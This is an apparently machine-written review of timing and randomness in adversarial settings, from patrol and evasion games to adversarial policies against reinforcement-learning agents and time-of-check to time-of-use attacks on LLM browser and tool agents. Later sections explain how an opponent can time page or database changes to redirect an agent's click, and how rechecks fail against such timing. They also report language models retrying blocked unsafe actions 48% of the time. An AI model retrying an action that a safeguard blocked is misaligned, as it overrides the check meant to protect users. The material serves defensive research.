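Suppose that the defender and the attacker each move once a day on average. The defender can move at even intervals from a random starting time, or use memoryless timing, which van Dijk and colleagues call exponential play. Their formulas give the defender the following shares of control, before costs:

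| Defender's timing | Attacker sees nothing and moves at even intervals | Attacker learns when the defender last moved |
|---|---|---|
| Even intervals, random start | 50% | close to 0% |
| Memoryless | 37% | 37% |

Against an attacker who sees nothing, moving at even intervals is better than moving at memoryless random times because it wastes fewer moves. A memoryless defender sometimes moves again so soon that the attacker has probably not retaken the resource. Van Dijk and colleagues prove a more general result for games in which each player draws its waiting times independently from its own fixed distribution. If the opponent sees nothing, even intervals with a random start beat every other such schedule with the same average rate.

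An attacker who learns the time of the last reset can easily defeat a defender who resets at fixed intervals. Once the attacker knows one reset time and the interval, they can predict every later reset, move just after each one, and hold the resource almost all the time. Such attackers are realistic, since someone with a stolen password can find out roughly when the owner changed it by trying to log in.

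If a defender's timing is memoryless, seeing its past moves doesn't help an attacker predict the next one. The attacker's best response is to move at even intervals, as they would if they had seen nothing, or to give up if the defender moves often enough.

Moving often can also protect a predictable defender. Suppose an attacker needs ten hours of control to make up for the effort of each takeover. If the defender resets the password more than once every ten hours, attacking isn't worth the effort, even for an attacker who knows the exact timetable. A fixed patrol works the same way if it passes every point before an intruder can finish. The approach is practical only if the defender's own moves take little effort.

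As with the guard, memoryless timing is not the best kind of randomness. van Dijk and colleagues simulated a defender who waits for a fixed time after each move and then for a further random time. In one set of runs, each move took the equivalent of 5 units of time off the defender's score and 10 off the attacker's. A memoryless defender had to move every 10 units on average to make attacking pointless, and scored 0.50. A defender who always waited at least 12 units could make attacking pointless by moving about every 18 units, and scored 0.72. The attacker knew that the defender would not move during those 12 units, but could not gain from this. Across the ratios of defender to attacker deductions that they tried, the fixed wait raised the defender's benefit by between 15% and 140%. They did not find the best possible schedule.

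Regular intervals can be a weakness even if the opponent sees nothing. In *More on Emission Games*, Washburn (2020) analyses a sender who needs L minutes without interruption to get a message past a guard. The guard must leave the channel open for T minutes in total but may split this time into any number of pieces. A message gets through if it starts while the channel is open and the sender doesn't start another within L minutes.

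Suppose the sender starts a message every L minutes, beginning at a random moment. A guard who knows the interval, but has never seen a message, can open the channel for many tiny periods L minutes apart. Either all of these periods line up with the sender's starts or none do, and the guard can make a match as unlikely as they wish by shortening the periods. The random starting time therefore guarantees the sender nothing. The defender in FlipIt avoids this problem because the result about even intervals covers a narrower range of opponents.

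Washburn proves that if the guard can watch every start, the sender's best strategy is memoryless timing, with one start every L minutes on average. The sender then succeeds with probability 1 − exp(−T/(eL)), where e is about 2.718, or 31% when T equals L. The sender sometimes has to interrupt its own message, because otherwise the guard could wait for a message to start while the channel was closed and then safely open the channel while the sender finished.

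### A ship that cannot see the bomb

The oldest of these problems comes from the Second World War. Washburn believes it began with an attack on the Japanese aircraft carrier *Hiryu* at the Battle of Midway. American bombers attacked from 20,000 feet, and every bomb missed. A bomb takes about a minute to fall that far, and a carrier can manoeuvre a good deal in that time.

In the simplified game that mathematicians studied after the war, a ship sits on a long row of points and must move one point left or right at every step. A bomber watches for as long as it likes, then drops its only bomb on any point. The bomb takes n steps to land, and the ship doesn't know about it until then. Faster reactions cannot close this timing gap because the ship has nothing to react to, so its only protection is that the bomber has to guess where it will be.

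If n = 1, the ship tosses a coin at each step and the bomber hits half the time. If n = 2, the ship can end up in three places: two points to the left, two points to the right, or where it is now. Ideally, each would have a probability of one third, but Isaacs shows that the ship cannot maintain these probabilities.

Suppose the ship has just moved left. To make the three places equally likely, it must continue left with probability 2/3 and turn back with probability 1/3. It can reach the point two places to the right only by turning back and then moving right again. For that point to have probability 1/3, a ship that has turned back must always move right again. The bomber can therefore wait for the ship to turn back and then drop the bomb. The bomber then knows the ship's next move and must guess only the one after, so it hits at least half the time.

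The ship needs probabilities that it can keep up at every step. Let x be the probability that it reverses direction. Two steps later, the probabilities of its position are:

- (1 − x)² for two points further on, if it never reverses
- x(1 − x) for two points back, if it reverses and then keeps going
- x for the point where it started, since the other two add up to 1 − x

The bomber aims at the likeliest place. As x grows, the first probability falls and the third rises, so the ship does best where they are equal:

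x = (1 − x)², which gives x = (3 − √5)/2 ≈ 0.382

The ship should therefore keep going with probability 0.618 and reverse with probability 0.382, which limits the bomber to hitting 38.2% of the time. If the ship tossed a fair coin at every step, it would be back where it started half the time, and the bomber could hit it that often by aiming there.

This calculation shows that the ship can hold the bomber to 38.2%. Proving that the ship has no better strategy is much harder. Ferguson, in *On Discrete Evasion Games with a Two-Move Information Lag*, credits the first proof to Dubins in 1953 and an independent one to Isaacs and Karlin, and adds a third. The bomber can get as close to 38.2% as it likes but can't guarantee exactly that. Washburn (1971), in *An Introduction to Evasion Games*, explains that the bomber always gains by waiting a little longer before dropping the bomb, but never by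 waiting for ever.

A ship with more choices is harder to hit. Ferguson solves the two-step game for a ship that moves along the edges of a honeycomb, where three paths meet at every corner. The ship should return to the corner it just left with probability 0.172 and take each of the other two paths with probability 0.414. The bomber's chance of a hit then falls to 17.2%.

No one has solved the three-step game on a line exactly. Ferguson shows that its value is between 0.284 and 0.294, and Washburn's 2020 paper still lists it as unsolved. To guarantee the upper figure, the ship has to consider its last two moves. Ferguson reports a conjecture that no strategy with a finite memory is optimal. Ferguson and Shapley prove this in *Gleason's Game* for a different game, in which both players have delayed information. So even an agent that knows it should randomise may find it very difficult to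 work out the best way.

Washburn's 1971 survey shows how naive randomness can fail. He imagines a ship that can move along a line at any speed up to a limit, and a bomber whose bomb takes a fixed time to fall. If the ship picks a random velocity and keeps it for that long, the bomber can measure the velocity just after a change and work out where the ship will be when the bomb lands. If the ship changes velocity very often, its movements cancel out and it hardly goes anywhere. Either way, an accurate bomber can be almost certain of a hit, even with a small bomb.

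He suggests that the ship should reverse direction at memoryless times. If the bomb can destroy half of the stretch the ship could reach, the ship does best by reversing about 2.3 times, on average, while the bomb falls, and the bomber hits about two-thirds of the time. The ship could reduce this to one half if it were equally likely to be anywhere within reach, but it cannot arrange that for every moment at once.

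### Where randomness does not help

An agent can benefit from randomness only while it has a choice to make. In *Footsies*, a fighter can attack at unpredictable times so that the opponent is less often in position to punish a miss. But after a miss, the fighter cannot act for 15 frames, and the opponent can see this. The patrol robots have the same problem with an intruder who needs less than 13 seconds. The claim that delay hurts only a predictable agent therefore doesn't hold for a commitment period, when anyone who knows the rules can predict the agent.

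The agent also has to keep its random choices secret. Agmon and colleagues mention that robots could coordinate their turns by starting identical random-number generators from the same number. An intruder who obtained that number could calculate every turn in advance, making the patrol as predictable as one that never turns.

Most of these results are proofs about simplified games in which the opponent knows the agent's policy and can wait indefinitely. The guarantees are therefore trustworthy within each model, but an agent gives something up to obtain them. The guard with memoryless visits lets in 61% of uninformed intruders to stop some of the informed ones. With these numbers, memoryless visits catch more intruders overall than the fixed patrol only if more than about 21% of intruders know the schedule. It is therefore important to find out how easily an opponent can learn a schedule,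 as experiments with learning intruders try to do.

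## The case that agents are exploited because they never trained against such an opponent

An intruder can learn a patrol's schedule by watching it, but an opponent who can play an agent many times doesn't need to know there is a schedule. They can try different things and keep whatever wins. Researchers in adversarial reinforcement learning train programs to do this. They think an agent is weak in situations that never came up in its training, and that an opponent wins by steering it into one. An agent could therefore have up-to-date information, behave unpredictably and still lose to a way of playing that it never faced in training.

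### Making the agent part of the environment

The method needs an agent that has stopped learning. *Adversarial Policies* argues that this is realistic, since engineers normally test a safety-critical system and then freeze it, so that further training cannot introduce new faults. Once the agent is fixed, the attacker can turn a two-player game into a problem for one player:

1. Start with the full game. In state w the agent plays a and the attacker plays b, and the rules give the probability p( w′ | w, a, b ) of each next state w′.
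2. Freeze the agent. In state w it now plays a with probability π(a | w), and these probabilities never change.
3. Average over the agent's moves, which gives p_π( w′ | w, b ) = Σ_a π(a | w) × p( w′ | w, a, b ). Average the attacker's rewards in the same way.
4. Only the attacker's move b is left to choose, so this is an ordinary MDP. The attacker looks for the policy with the highest expected value of r(0) + γr(1) + γ²r(2) + …, where r(t) is its reward at step t and γ is a number just below 1 that gives later rewards less weight.

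Here the attacker makes the calculation about the agent, but an agent that acts on old information can make the same calculation about an opponent who never changes.

The attacker can use reinforcement learning, because each move the agent plays is a sample from π. It doesn't have to know the agent's probabilities or work out the sum. It doesn't need to randomise either, even if the agent does. For example, always playing paper is the best reply to someone who favours rock and plays paper and scissors equally often.

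A small example shows how this search can find a timing gap. Suppose a scripted fighter repeats a four-step cycle in which it punches at step 0, recovers during steps 1 and 2, and blocks at step 3. The attacker stands just out of reach and needs one step to move in and hit. If it starts at step 0 or 1, it hits the fighter during recovery and scores 1. If it starts at step 2, the fighter blocks and it scores 0. If it starts at step 3, it moves into the next punch and scores −1. An attacker that tries each option a few times will settle on steps 0 and 1 without any concept of recovery.

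That works only if the attacker can tell where the fighter is in its cycle. Otherwise the attacker strikes at a random moment and scores (1 + 1 + 0 − 1)/4 = 1/4 on average. In general, the state w has to include everything the agent's choice depends on, such as a clock or its memory of earlier events. An attacker who cannot see these has to infer them from the agent's behaviour, which makes the search harder.

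Nothing in the method favours timing gaps over other weaknesses. The attacker gets its reward for winning, however it wins.

### Winning from the ground

*Adversarial Policies* attacked agents that another group had trained for games between simulated robots. In *You Shall Not Pass*, a runner tries to cross a line that a blocker defends. *Kick and Defend* is a penalty shoot-out. The other two are sumo games, one for humanoids and one for four-legged robots called ants.

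The victims had trained by self-play, against randomly chosen old versions of their opponents, for 680 million to 1,360 million time steps. Each attacker trained for 20 million time steps, less than 3% as many, which took about eight hours on four processor cores. Its only reward came at the end of a game, positive for a win and negative for a loss or a draw.

In *You Shall Not Pass*, the best attacker stopped the runner in 86% of games, while a normal blocker stopped it in 47%. The attacker lay on the ground in a contorted position the whole time, and the runner fell over without being touched.

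In sumo, a robot that falls over loses, so the attackers learned to kneel in the middle of the ring. One victim fell over in 88% of bouts while trying to tackle the kneeling robot. Two other victims lost 62% and 45% of their bouts to the attackers, less often than they lost to the best normal opponent.

To find out why the runner fell, the researchers hid the blocker from it. They replaced the blocker's position in the runner's observations with a fixed value, typical of the start of a game, and changed nothing else. The blocker then won the following share of games:

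| Blocker | Runner sees the blocker | Runner cannot see the blocker |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 47% | 78% |
| Trained attacker | 86% | 1% |

A runner that could not see the attacker almost always got past it, so the attacker's wins must have depended on the runner seeing it. Old information cannot explain those wins, because the runner normally saw the current state of the game before each move and did far better when its information about the attacker was permanently out of date. The victims' policies were partly random, but this did not protect them.

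The researchers then fitted a statistical model to the activity inside a victim's network when it played a normal opponent. They used the model to judge how unusual the activity was against other opponents. Activity against the trained attacker was the least likely under this model, which supports the idea that the attacker creates unfamiliar situations.

However, unfamiliarity cannot be the whole explanation. An opponent that moved at random produced activity almost as unusual, but it won less than 1% of the time in the sumo games and *You Shall Not Pass*, and an opponent that did not move did equally badly. The exception was *Kick and Defend*, where these simple opponents won up to half of the games. Most victims could therefore cope with strange behaviour in general, but the attackers had found specific behaviour that defeated them.

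The attack worked poorly in the ant version of sumo. The researchers suggest that an attack works better when the victim observes more about the attacker, and 24 numbers describe a humanoid's joint positions while only 15 describe an ant's. But it may simply be harder to make an ant fall, because it has four legs.

Self-play keeps matching an agent with opponents as good as itself, but Gleave (2020) argues in *Physically realistic attacks on deep reinforcement learning* that it relies on skill being transitive, meaning that an agent that beats strong opponents will also beat weak ones. Skill isn't transitive in these games, since a runner that sees its opponent does better against a normal blocker, while one that doesn't does better against the attacker. Gleave adds that people would struggle to find such weaknesses by hand, because the attackers don't look dangerous. Retraining a victim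 against its attacker stopped that attacker, but the researchers could then train a new one that won.

### An attack on a StarCraft bot

*Ruling StarCraft Game Spitefully*, which Xing, Guo and colleagues presented at the Black Hat security conference in 2020, describes a more deliberate version of the attack. They argued that an attacker rewarded only for winning gets little guidance about where its victim is weak, so they made two additions.

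One method rewards the attacker for making the victim do badly. The attacker trains a second network to estimate how much reward the victim can expect, and tries to reduce that reward. In a resource-collecting game, for example, an ordinary attacker would concentrate on collecting more for itself, while this one would also learn to get in the victim's way.

The other addition has the attacker look for the time steps at which the victim's choice depends on what the attacker is doing. At those steps, the attacker picks the action that changes the victim's choice the most.

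The attacker chooses to strike when the agent is responding to it most, which is the opposite of exploiting a timing gap. Faster reactions would not help the victim and might even give the attacker more chances.

Xing and colleagues tried the method on the four robot games and on *StarCraft II*, with both sides playing Zerg. Their attackers outperformed those trained by the earlier method in most of the games. In ant sumo they almost never won, but they learned to avoid losing. A bout is a draw if a robot falls out of the arena before the two have touched, so the attacker threw itself out as soon as the bout began. No amount of experience would help the victim there, because the weakness is in the rules.

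### When a fixed sequence is enough

If both the fixed agent and the game are free of randomness, the attacker's problem becomes even simpler. Each state then follows with certainty from the one before:

w(t + 1) = f( w(t), b(t) )

From a known starting state, the attacker can work out where each of its moves will lead. It can write down the moves of its best policy in advance and play them back at set times, without looking at the game, and do as well as it would with any other strategy.

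Ellis and colleagues used their clock-only squads to test how close a popular set of *StarCraft II* battles comes to this. On several easier maps, including one with three stalkers and five zealots on each side, the clock-only squads did as well as squads that could see the battle. On others, such as one with 27 units against 30, they won often, but clearly less often than squads that could see. They lost on four maps, including one where six zealots must hold a narrow passage against 24 zerglings.

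The researchers used two training methods and counted a map as a success if either worked. On one map, a clock-only squad learned nothing with the first method but did well with the second. Counting either result is a fair way to test whether a winning sequence exists, although it doesn't show that one is easy to find.

They also tried to predict, from the time step alone, the output of a trained network that estimates how much reward is still to come. For most of a battle, the typical error was only 5% to 10% of the average estimate, so the time step carried most of the information in the network's estimates.

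*SMAClite* (Michalski, Christianos and Albrecht, 2023) helps explain why the battles were so repetitive. The designers of the original maps had said that the game's built-in AI controlled the enemy at its "very difficult" level. Michalski and colleagues doubted this because the enemy's behaviour looked so simple. On three maps, they fixed the random seed, let their own units act at random and changed the difficulty level. The rewards stayed the same to at least ten decimal places. Nothing changed when they removed the AI player altogether.

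They concluded that the enemy units receive a single order, which the map's designers had written into the map file. It tells the units to march to a certain point, usually where the other side starts, and attack anything they meet on the way. The units still pick targets as they go but never get a new order, so the clock-only squads had beaten a very simple opponent.

So these battles show that a timed sequence can beat a scripted opponent in a nearly deterministic world, but not that the squads won by using a timing gap. A squad could win, for example, by shooting the right units in the right order, even if the enemy were free to respond throughout.

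A side result from *SMAClite*, a lightweight copy of the same battles, is better evidence of a timing gap. The copy has no attack animations, so every attack lands immediately. On a map with two stalkers against a spine crawler, a fixed defensive structure, many learned squads reach the maximum reward of 20 in the original game, but the best squads in the copy averaged about 15. The difference was in the same direction but smaller on a map where three stalkers have to keep shooting and retreating from five zealots.

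Michalski and colleagues believe the missing animations are the cause. In the original game, the crawler's attack takes 0.238 seconds, about twice as long as a stalker's, so a stalker can see it coming and step away at the last moment. If the researchers are right, removing the crawler's commitment period removed much of the squads' advantage. But units in the copy also move around one another differently, and the researchers did not restore the animations to test this.

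To make the battles less repetitive, Ellis and colleagues built new maps in which the game draws each team's unit types at random. It either scatters the two sides in mirror-image positions or surrounds one side with enemies. They also gave each type of unit its proper sight and attack ranges, with a floor on attack range for close-range fighters. The clock-only squads failed even on new maps where squads that could see often won.

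On these maps, a squad that sees only the clock has no information about the enemy, and its members don't know their own unit types, so they cannot tell whether to shoot from a distance or charge. The changes stop an opponent from replaying a memorised sequence, but they did not give the enemy a better policy, so an opponent that watches the battle can still learn how the enemy behaves and exploit it.

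### How people have beaten learned agents

People can also search for weaknesses, and a few well-known matches suggest that they use timing to do it. The best known is probably the live exhibition match in January 2019 in which the professional player MaNa beat AlphaStar, DeepMind's *StarCraft II* program. AlphaStar had won five games in a row against him the month before.

According to AI Impacts' *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*, MaNa won by exploiting AlphaStar's blatant failure to manage its units sensibly. Other accounts disagree about how much that mattered. Team Liquid's *AlphaStar AI goes 10-1 against human pros in demonstration* (2019) credits careful scouting and an overpowering army. In the comments, one reader argues that the problem was AlphaStar responding the same way each time MaNa raided with a transport ship, but another says MaNa himself denied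 that the raids had won him the match.

MaNa also faced a different agent from the one that had beaten him. According to TechSpot's *A human player finally beat DeepMind's AlphaStar AI at StarCraft II*, DeepMind had spent about a week training the new agent, which had to choose where to look instead of seeing the map from above. This was a single match against a different agent, and the cause of the result is disputed, so it is poor evidence that repeated, well-timed raids beat AlphaStar.

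*Beating the World's Best at Super Smash Bros. with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Firoiu, Whitney and Tenenbaum, 2017) describes an agent that learned to play *Super Smash Bros. Melee* by training for two weeks against old versions of itself. In the listed results against ten ranked players, it scored 65 knockouts and suffered 36. It reacted in 33 milliseconds, far faster than a person can.

One player found that they could beat the agent by crouching at the edge of the stage. The agent refused to attack and eventually fell off the other side. Crouching needs no timing, so slow reactions cannot have been the cause. The researchers suspect that the agent had never met this strategy because it had only played against copies of itself. They later trained six networks against one another, each with a different character, and did not see the strange behaviour again. This fits their explanation,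 although the characters had changed as well as the variety of opponents.

The same researchers describe a much better example of exploited timing, in which the loser was the game's built-in scripted opponent. They trained agents against it at its hardest setting. With one training method, the agents consistently learned to stand at the edge of the stage and let the scripted character start a two-attack sequence. The first attack hit the agent, but the second missed and the scripted character killed itself, presumably by going over the edge.

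Firoiu and colleagues note that players in this game generally cannot abort an attack once they start it, so the script probably could not stop its own fall. Agents trained by a second method beat the same script with ordinary attacks and counter-attacks, so it had other weaknesses too.

Players found something close to a repeated timed manoeuvre in *Dota 2*, a game in which each side tries to destroy the other's base with the help of computer-controlled soldiers called creeps. OpenAI's *More on Dota 2* (2017) describes a learned bot for one-against-one matches that had beaten several top professionals. OpenAI then let visitors to a tournament play more than 1,000 games against it and try to win by any means. They found three kinds of exploit:

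- **Luring creeps away:** A player attracted the bot's creeps just as they appeared, and did so again and again until dozens were chasing the player around the map. Without their support, the bot eventually lost its tower.
- **Buying speed:** A player bought two items that made them much faster than the bot at the start. This gave them a quick first kill, and they then used the head start to get a second.
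- **Hitting early:** Some highly ranked players killed the bot at the very start by landing three to five spells in quick succession.

Luring creeps takes good timing, but the player times it to the game's clock, not to any delay in the bot. The bot had time to respond while the crowd of creeps grew, but apparently had not learned how. The third exploit depends more on speed, and OpenAI says it requires a lot of skill.

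A few days earlier, the professional player Pajkatt had won a game against a previous version of the bot. He lured it into a fight and then healed himself with a magic wand, which players don't usually buy so early. OpenAI says that the bot was generally very good at judging who would win a fight but had never played against anyone with an early wand. This case fits the missing-experience explanation best, because OpenAI knew which items the bot had encountered in training.

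OpenAI Five, the later system for teams of five, trained on more varied games. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes randomising the characters and their item purchases. The system played 80% of its training games against its current self and 20% against older versions.

In April 2019, OpenAI let the public play against OpenAI Five for four days to see whether creative or unusual play could beat it consistently. It won 7,215 of 7,257 games, or 99.4%. People abandoned 3,140 of those games, many of which they were already losing. OpenAI Five won 99% of the other 4,117. PCGamesInsider.biz quotes Greg Brockman, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, as saying that nobody found the kind of easy exploit that works on hand-programmed bots.

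OpenAI Five was not easy to beat, even though it took 217 milliseconds to react on average, more than six times as long as the *Super Smash Bros.* agent that lost to a crouching player. The games are too different for a direct comparison, but fast reactions were clearly not enough to protect the *Smash* agent. OpenAI Five's 42 losses were to 29 teams, so at least one team won more than once, and a single team could have won as many as 14 times. Some team may have found a method that it could repeat, but the totals alone don't show whether one did.

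## The case that the rules let an opponent move between check and action

Even an agent that has trained against every kind of opponent can fail if someone swaps what it is about to act on. Computer-security researchers have long known about this problem with files. A program checks that a user is allowed to open a file called "report", then opens "report". Between the two steps, the user makes that name point to a different file, so the program opens one the user has no right to read. The program has followed its instructions correctly, and a faster program would only leave less time for the swap.

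Security researchers blame the interface, which checks and opens files in separate operations and lets other people make changes in between. *Atomicity for Agents* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes two standard remedies. A program can keep a direct reference to the file instead of using its name, so later changes to the name make no difference. Or the operating system can check and open the file in a single atomic operation, meaning one that nothing can interrupt. Some economists make a similar argument about stock exchanges, where a trader's offer can stay open after its price has gone out of date, and want to change how the exchange handles time.

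### When the same click means something else

Jiang and colleagues apply the idea to browser agents, which read a web page, use a language model to choose an action, and then click or type. The time-of-check to time-of-use (TOCTOU) window runs from when the agent observes the page (the check) to when its action reaches the page (the use).

Write s_c and s_u for the state of the page at those two times. Write Bind(a, s) for whatever the action a refers to in state s, such as a particular button or price. The agent is vulnerable when

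s_c ≠ s_u and Bind(a, s_c) ≠ Bind(a, s_u)

So a change to the page does harm only if it makes the same action refer to something else. If only the background colour changes, the click still lands on the same button. But if the agent plans to click where it has seen a "Continue reading" button, and an advertisement loads over that button first, the click opens the advertisement. Jiang and colleagues found a natural example on the Forbes homepage, where a late-loading advertisement covered part of the area that a reader would click.

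They sort page changes into three classes:

- **Layout:** An element moves, disappears or ends up underneath something else.
- **Data:** The button stays where it was, but a value that the agent relied on changes. For example, a ticket goes from $500 to $700 after the agent has decided to buy it for $600 or less.
- **Expiry:** A one-time password or a CAPTCHA puzzle runs out before the agent submits it.

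The formal condition fits expiry less well, because an expired password is still the same password and the agent types it into the same box. An opponent doesn't have to do anything, either. The agent has missed a deadline, and faster planning would solve the problem.

These windows can last several seconds. Xu (2026), in *Temporal UI State Inconsistency in Desktop GUI Agents*, timed an agent that controls a desktop computer through screenshots and mouse clicks. Over ten tasks, the agent took an average of 6.5 seconds to get from screenshot to action, ranging from 3.2 to 13.2 seconds. The average is about ten times the age of the oldest camera images in the robot tests.

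### Ten agents and fourteen cases

Jiang and colleagues tested ten popular open-source agents. They built nine web pages that changed on a fixed schedule, each with a simple instruction and a clear rule for judging the result. Three pages tested layout, four tested data and two tested expiry. They added five cases on real websites: rotating promotions on eBay and Amazon, live prices on Yahoo Finance and CoinMarketCap, and a Google Sheets spreadsheet that several people edited at once.

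| Agents | Layout cases failed | Data cases failed | Expiry cases failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-E, WebVoyager and Browser-Use | 0 of 5 | 7 of 7 | 2 of 2 |
| Each of the other seven | 5 of 5 | 7 of 7 | 2 of 2 |

The three agents that passed the layout cases select an element in the page's underlying code and act on that element, rather than clicking at a point on the screen. If the element moves, the action follows it, and if the element disappears, the action usually fails instead of hitting something else. This is similar to a program keeping a reference to a file instead of relying on its name. Midscene, another agent, also reads the page's code but clicks by screen coordinates, and it failed every case.

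This comparison supports the interface explanation over the old-information one. The three successful agents planned from an old view of the page, as the others did, but their actions referred to page elements, which are more stable targets. The comparison isn't a controlled experiment, because the ten agents differ in many other ways. Acting on elements also did not help when the data on the page changed, since an agent can press the right button at the wrong price.

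The results show that a well-timed change defeats these agents, but not how often an opponent would manage to make one, because Jiang and colleagues scheduled the changes on their own pages to test this weakness. On the two live price pages, they also counted an agent as failing if the price it reported was no longer the one on the page. That standard is very strict, since these prices change every few seconds and even a person reading them aloud would sometimes fail.

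### Checking again just before acting

Their remedy is to validate the page immediately before each action:

1. When the agent observes the page, the browser starts to record changes.
2. While the agent plans, the browser notes every new or missing element, every change of text or size, and every change to an attribute that affects what an element does. It ignores purely cosmetic changes such as a new background colour.
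3. Just before the agent acts, its software looks at the record.
4. If the record is empty, the action goes ahead. Otherwise the software cancels the action and alerts the user.

They added validation to OpenAI's sample browser agent, which had failed all fourteen cases. They ran each case ten times and counted it as a failure if any run went wrong. With validation, the agent failed none. When given a written instruction to watch for page updates instead, it still failed all fourteen. Validation added less than 0.05 seconds to each step.

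A small gap remains because the browser still runs the last check and the click as separate operations. Jiang and colleagues measured this gap at about 0.13 seconds. If planning takes 10 seconds, validation shortens the window by a factor of about 77.

They also worked out how often an opponent could hit such a small window. Suppose the planning time is equally likely to be anything from a to b seconds, and the remaining window lasts w seconds. An opponent who schedules one change for time t succeeds if planning ends between t − w and t, so when w is smaller than b − a, the chance is at most

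w / (b − a)

Their agent took between 10 and 15 seconds to plan. Dividing the remaining window of 0.13 seconds by this 5-second range predicts a success rate of 2.6%, or 26 successes in 1,000 attempts. In 1,000 real trials with the change always at 13 seconds, the opponent succeeded twice. In another 1,000, with the change at a random moment between 10 and 15 seconds, it succeeded three times. The formula overestimated the success rate roughly tenfold. Jiang and colleagues point out that real planning times don't have such exact limits and that the remaining window also varies.

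The agent is protected both because the window is short and because the opponent can't tell when it will open. This randomness helps the agent as it helps a patrol robot, though here nobody designed it. If planning always took the same time to within 0.13 seconds, a well-informed opponent could succeed every time, according to the formula.

### What happens on a busy page

The results show how often the protected agent did something wrong, not how often it finished its task, so an agent that never clicked on anything would do as well in most of these tests as one with perfect validation. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that advertisements and other harmless updates will cause needless interruptions, but they don't measure how many.

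A rough calculation suggests that the problem could be serious. Suppose changes that count arrive at random, once every m seconds on average, and planning takes R seconds. The chance that nothing changes during planning is exp(−R/m). With R = 10, this gives the following results:

| Average time between changes | Chance that an action goes ahead | Average attempts per action |
|---|---|---|
| 60 seconds | 85% | 1.2 |
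| 10 seconds | 37% | 2.7 |
| 3 seconds | 3.6% | 28 |

On the busiest of these pages, an agent that kept trying would need nearly five minutes for a single click. An opponent could use a page that never stops changing to keep a validated agent from completing its task. Jiang and colleagues give their attacker this goal, among others. Validation would still be worthwhile for a purchase, where no action is much better than a wrong one.

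Xu tried a different check, which compares a fresh screenshot with the old one just before the click and looks for suspicious new windows. It stopped the action in all 180 trials in which an attacker changed something visible, and it took less than a tenth of a second. It raised no false alarms in 30 trials without an attacker, but little was happening on the desktop in those trials. The check cancels an action if more than 0.2% of the pixels outside the area around the click have changed, so a playing video would probably set it off. The check missed 44 of the 45 changes that left no visible trace, and Xu attributes the one it caught to an unrelated animation.

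Both checks test whether anything has changed, when they should test whether the change matters. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (Zheng, Long and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent about to release a set of data because the data have passed validation. The release is still safe if someone adds an audit note to the record in the meantime, but not if someone marks the validation as failed, even though both edits give the record a new version number.

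The study compared several guards on sixteen kinds of database operation, such as restarting a job, deleting a file or granting someone access. In most trials, another program made a change just before the agent's action took effect.

| Guard | When it cancels the action | Harmless changes that it blocked | Trials with an unsafe result | Trials with a safe, completed result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
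| None | Never | 0% | 45.5% | 54.5% |
| Global | Anything in the system has changed | 100% | 0% | 29.0% |
| Version | The record in question has changed | 80% | 0% | 38.1% |
| Conditions | The facts that the action needs no longer hold | 0% | 0% | 74.4% |

The last column also counts trials in which the other program had already done the job correctly.

Zheng and colleagues then simulated a busy system with sixteen programs, each making changes 20 times a second. When they raised the share of harmless changes from 10% to 70%, the share of all attempts that the version guard needlessly cancelled rose from 4.8% to 45.5%. At 70%, the conditions guard completed 77.8% of attempts safely, the version guard 33.5% and the global guard only 3.5%. The simulation used databases rather than web pages, but it is the closest measurement of what a browser agent might face on a busy site.

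The conditions guard depends on someone listing the right conditions. Zheng and colleagues tried five dangers the lists left out, such as an approval that expires after the agent reads it. The conditions guard let all five through in every trial. The version guard caught three, because those three changed the record the agent was about to alter. The other two, a new reference to a file and a used-up quota, changed something stored elsewhere, and all three guards missed them.

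A designer therefore has to choose between a broad guard that stops a lot of harmless work and a narrow one that stops only the dangers someone has foreseen. For a purchase, it is easy to write down the most important condition, that the final price be no more than $600. It is much harder to list every change to a web page that could alter what a click does.

Cancelling an unsafe action may not be enough, because the agent may try it again. Zheng and colleagues blocked actions that had become unsafe and watched how four language models responded. When the models learned only that the version had changed and saw a possibly outdated copy of the record, they retried the unsafe action 48.2% of the time. When the message named the failed condition and gave its current value, they retried it 1.6% of the time.

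### A second look is not an atomic check

Zheng and colleagues also tested an agent whose software rechecked the conditions and then wrote to the database as a separate step. When other programs made changes at scattered moments, at most 0.2% of attempts had unsafe results in any setting they tried, compared with up to 66% for an agent without any check.

They then forced each change into the short gap between the recheck and the write. This made 45.5% of attempts unsafe, the same share as with no check. Rechecking therefore works very well against accidental changes, but it gives no protection against an opponent who can time a change to fall within that gap.

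A database can close that gap by testing the conditions and making the change in a single operation. It can also lock the record, which makes other programs wait until the agent has finished. Locking gave the best results in the main trials, with 89.8% completed safely and no unsafe changes. Locking is practical because the agent takes the lock only after it has finished thinking, and holds it for only about a thousandth of a second.

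Browsers have no equivalent, but Jiang and colleagues suggest two designs. A browser could briefly freeze a small part of the page while the agent checks and clicks, or it could accept an action together with a condition and carry out the action only if the condition still holds. The second design would let the agent think for as long as it needed, because the browser would reject the action if the condition had stopped holding in the meantime.

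### Gaps between one tool and the next

An agent can also leave a gap between two separate actions. For example, it may check a calendar to see whether an hour is free, spend time interpreting the answer and then book a meeting. Lilienthal and Hong (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, collected 66 tasks of this general kind from an existing test set covering banking, travel, office work and the messaging service Slack. They examined each by hand and found that 56 contained a check that could go out of date before the agent relied on it. No opponent took part in their experiments, so their figures are for opportunities, not successful attacks.

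They tried three defences:

- **Rewriting the request:** A language model rephrases the user's instructions to discourage risky plans. This reduced the number of vulnerable plans from 55 to 53.
- **Monitoring:** A language model reads the descriptions of the agent's tools and marks pairs that would be risky in sequence. The software stops the agent before it completes such a pair. This caught 25% of the vulnerable cases in the test set's reference solutions, but only 14% in the agent's own plans.
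- **Fusing tools:** The software combines two tools into one, so the agent doesn't stop to think between them. In the Slack tasks, this cut the average gap from 1.7 seconds to 0.07.

With all three together, the share of completed runs that contained a vulnerability fell from 12% to 8%. With 66 tasks, that is a fall from about eight runs to five, which could easily be chance. The 12% is also puzzling, because Lilienthal and Hong had marked 55 of the 66 plans as vulnerable and do not explain why so few completed runs were.

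Fusing tools is what the security view recommends, and it worked well at shortening the gap between check and action. The method is weaker at finding which pairs to fuse, because the monitor has only the tools' descriptions and not the user's request. Fusing also means the language model can no longer use the result of the check to decide whether to act, so someone has to decide in advance which results should allow the action, as with the conditions guard.

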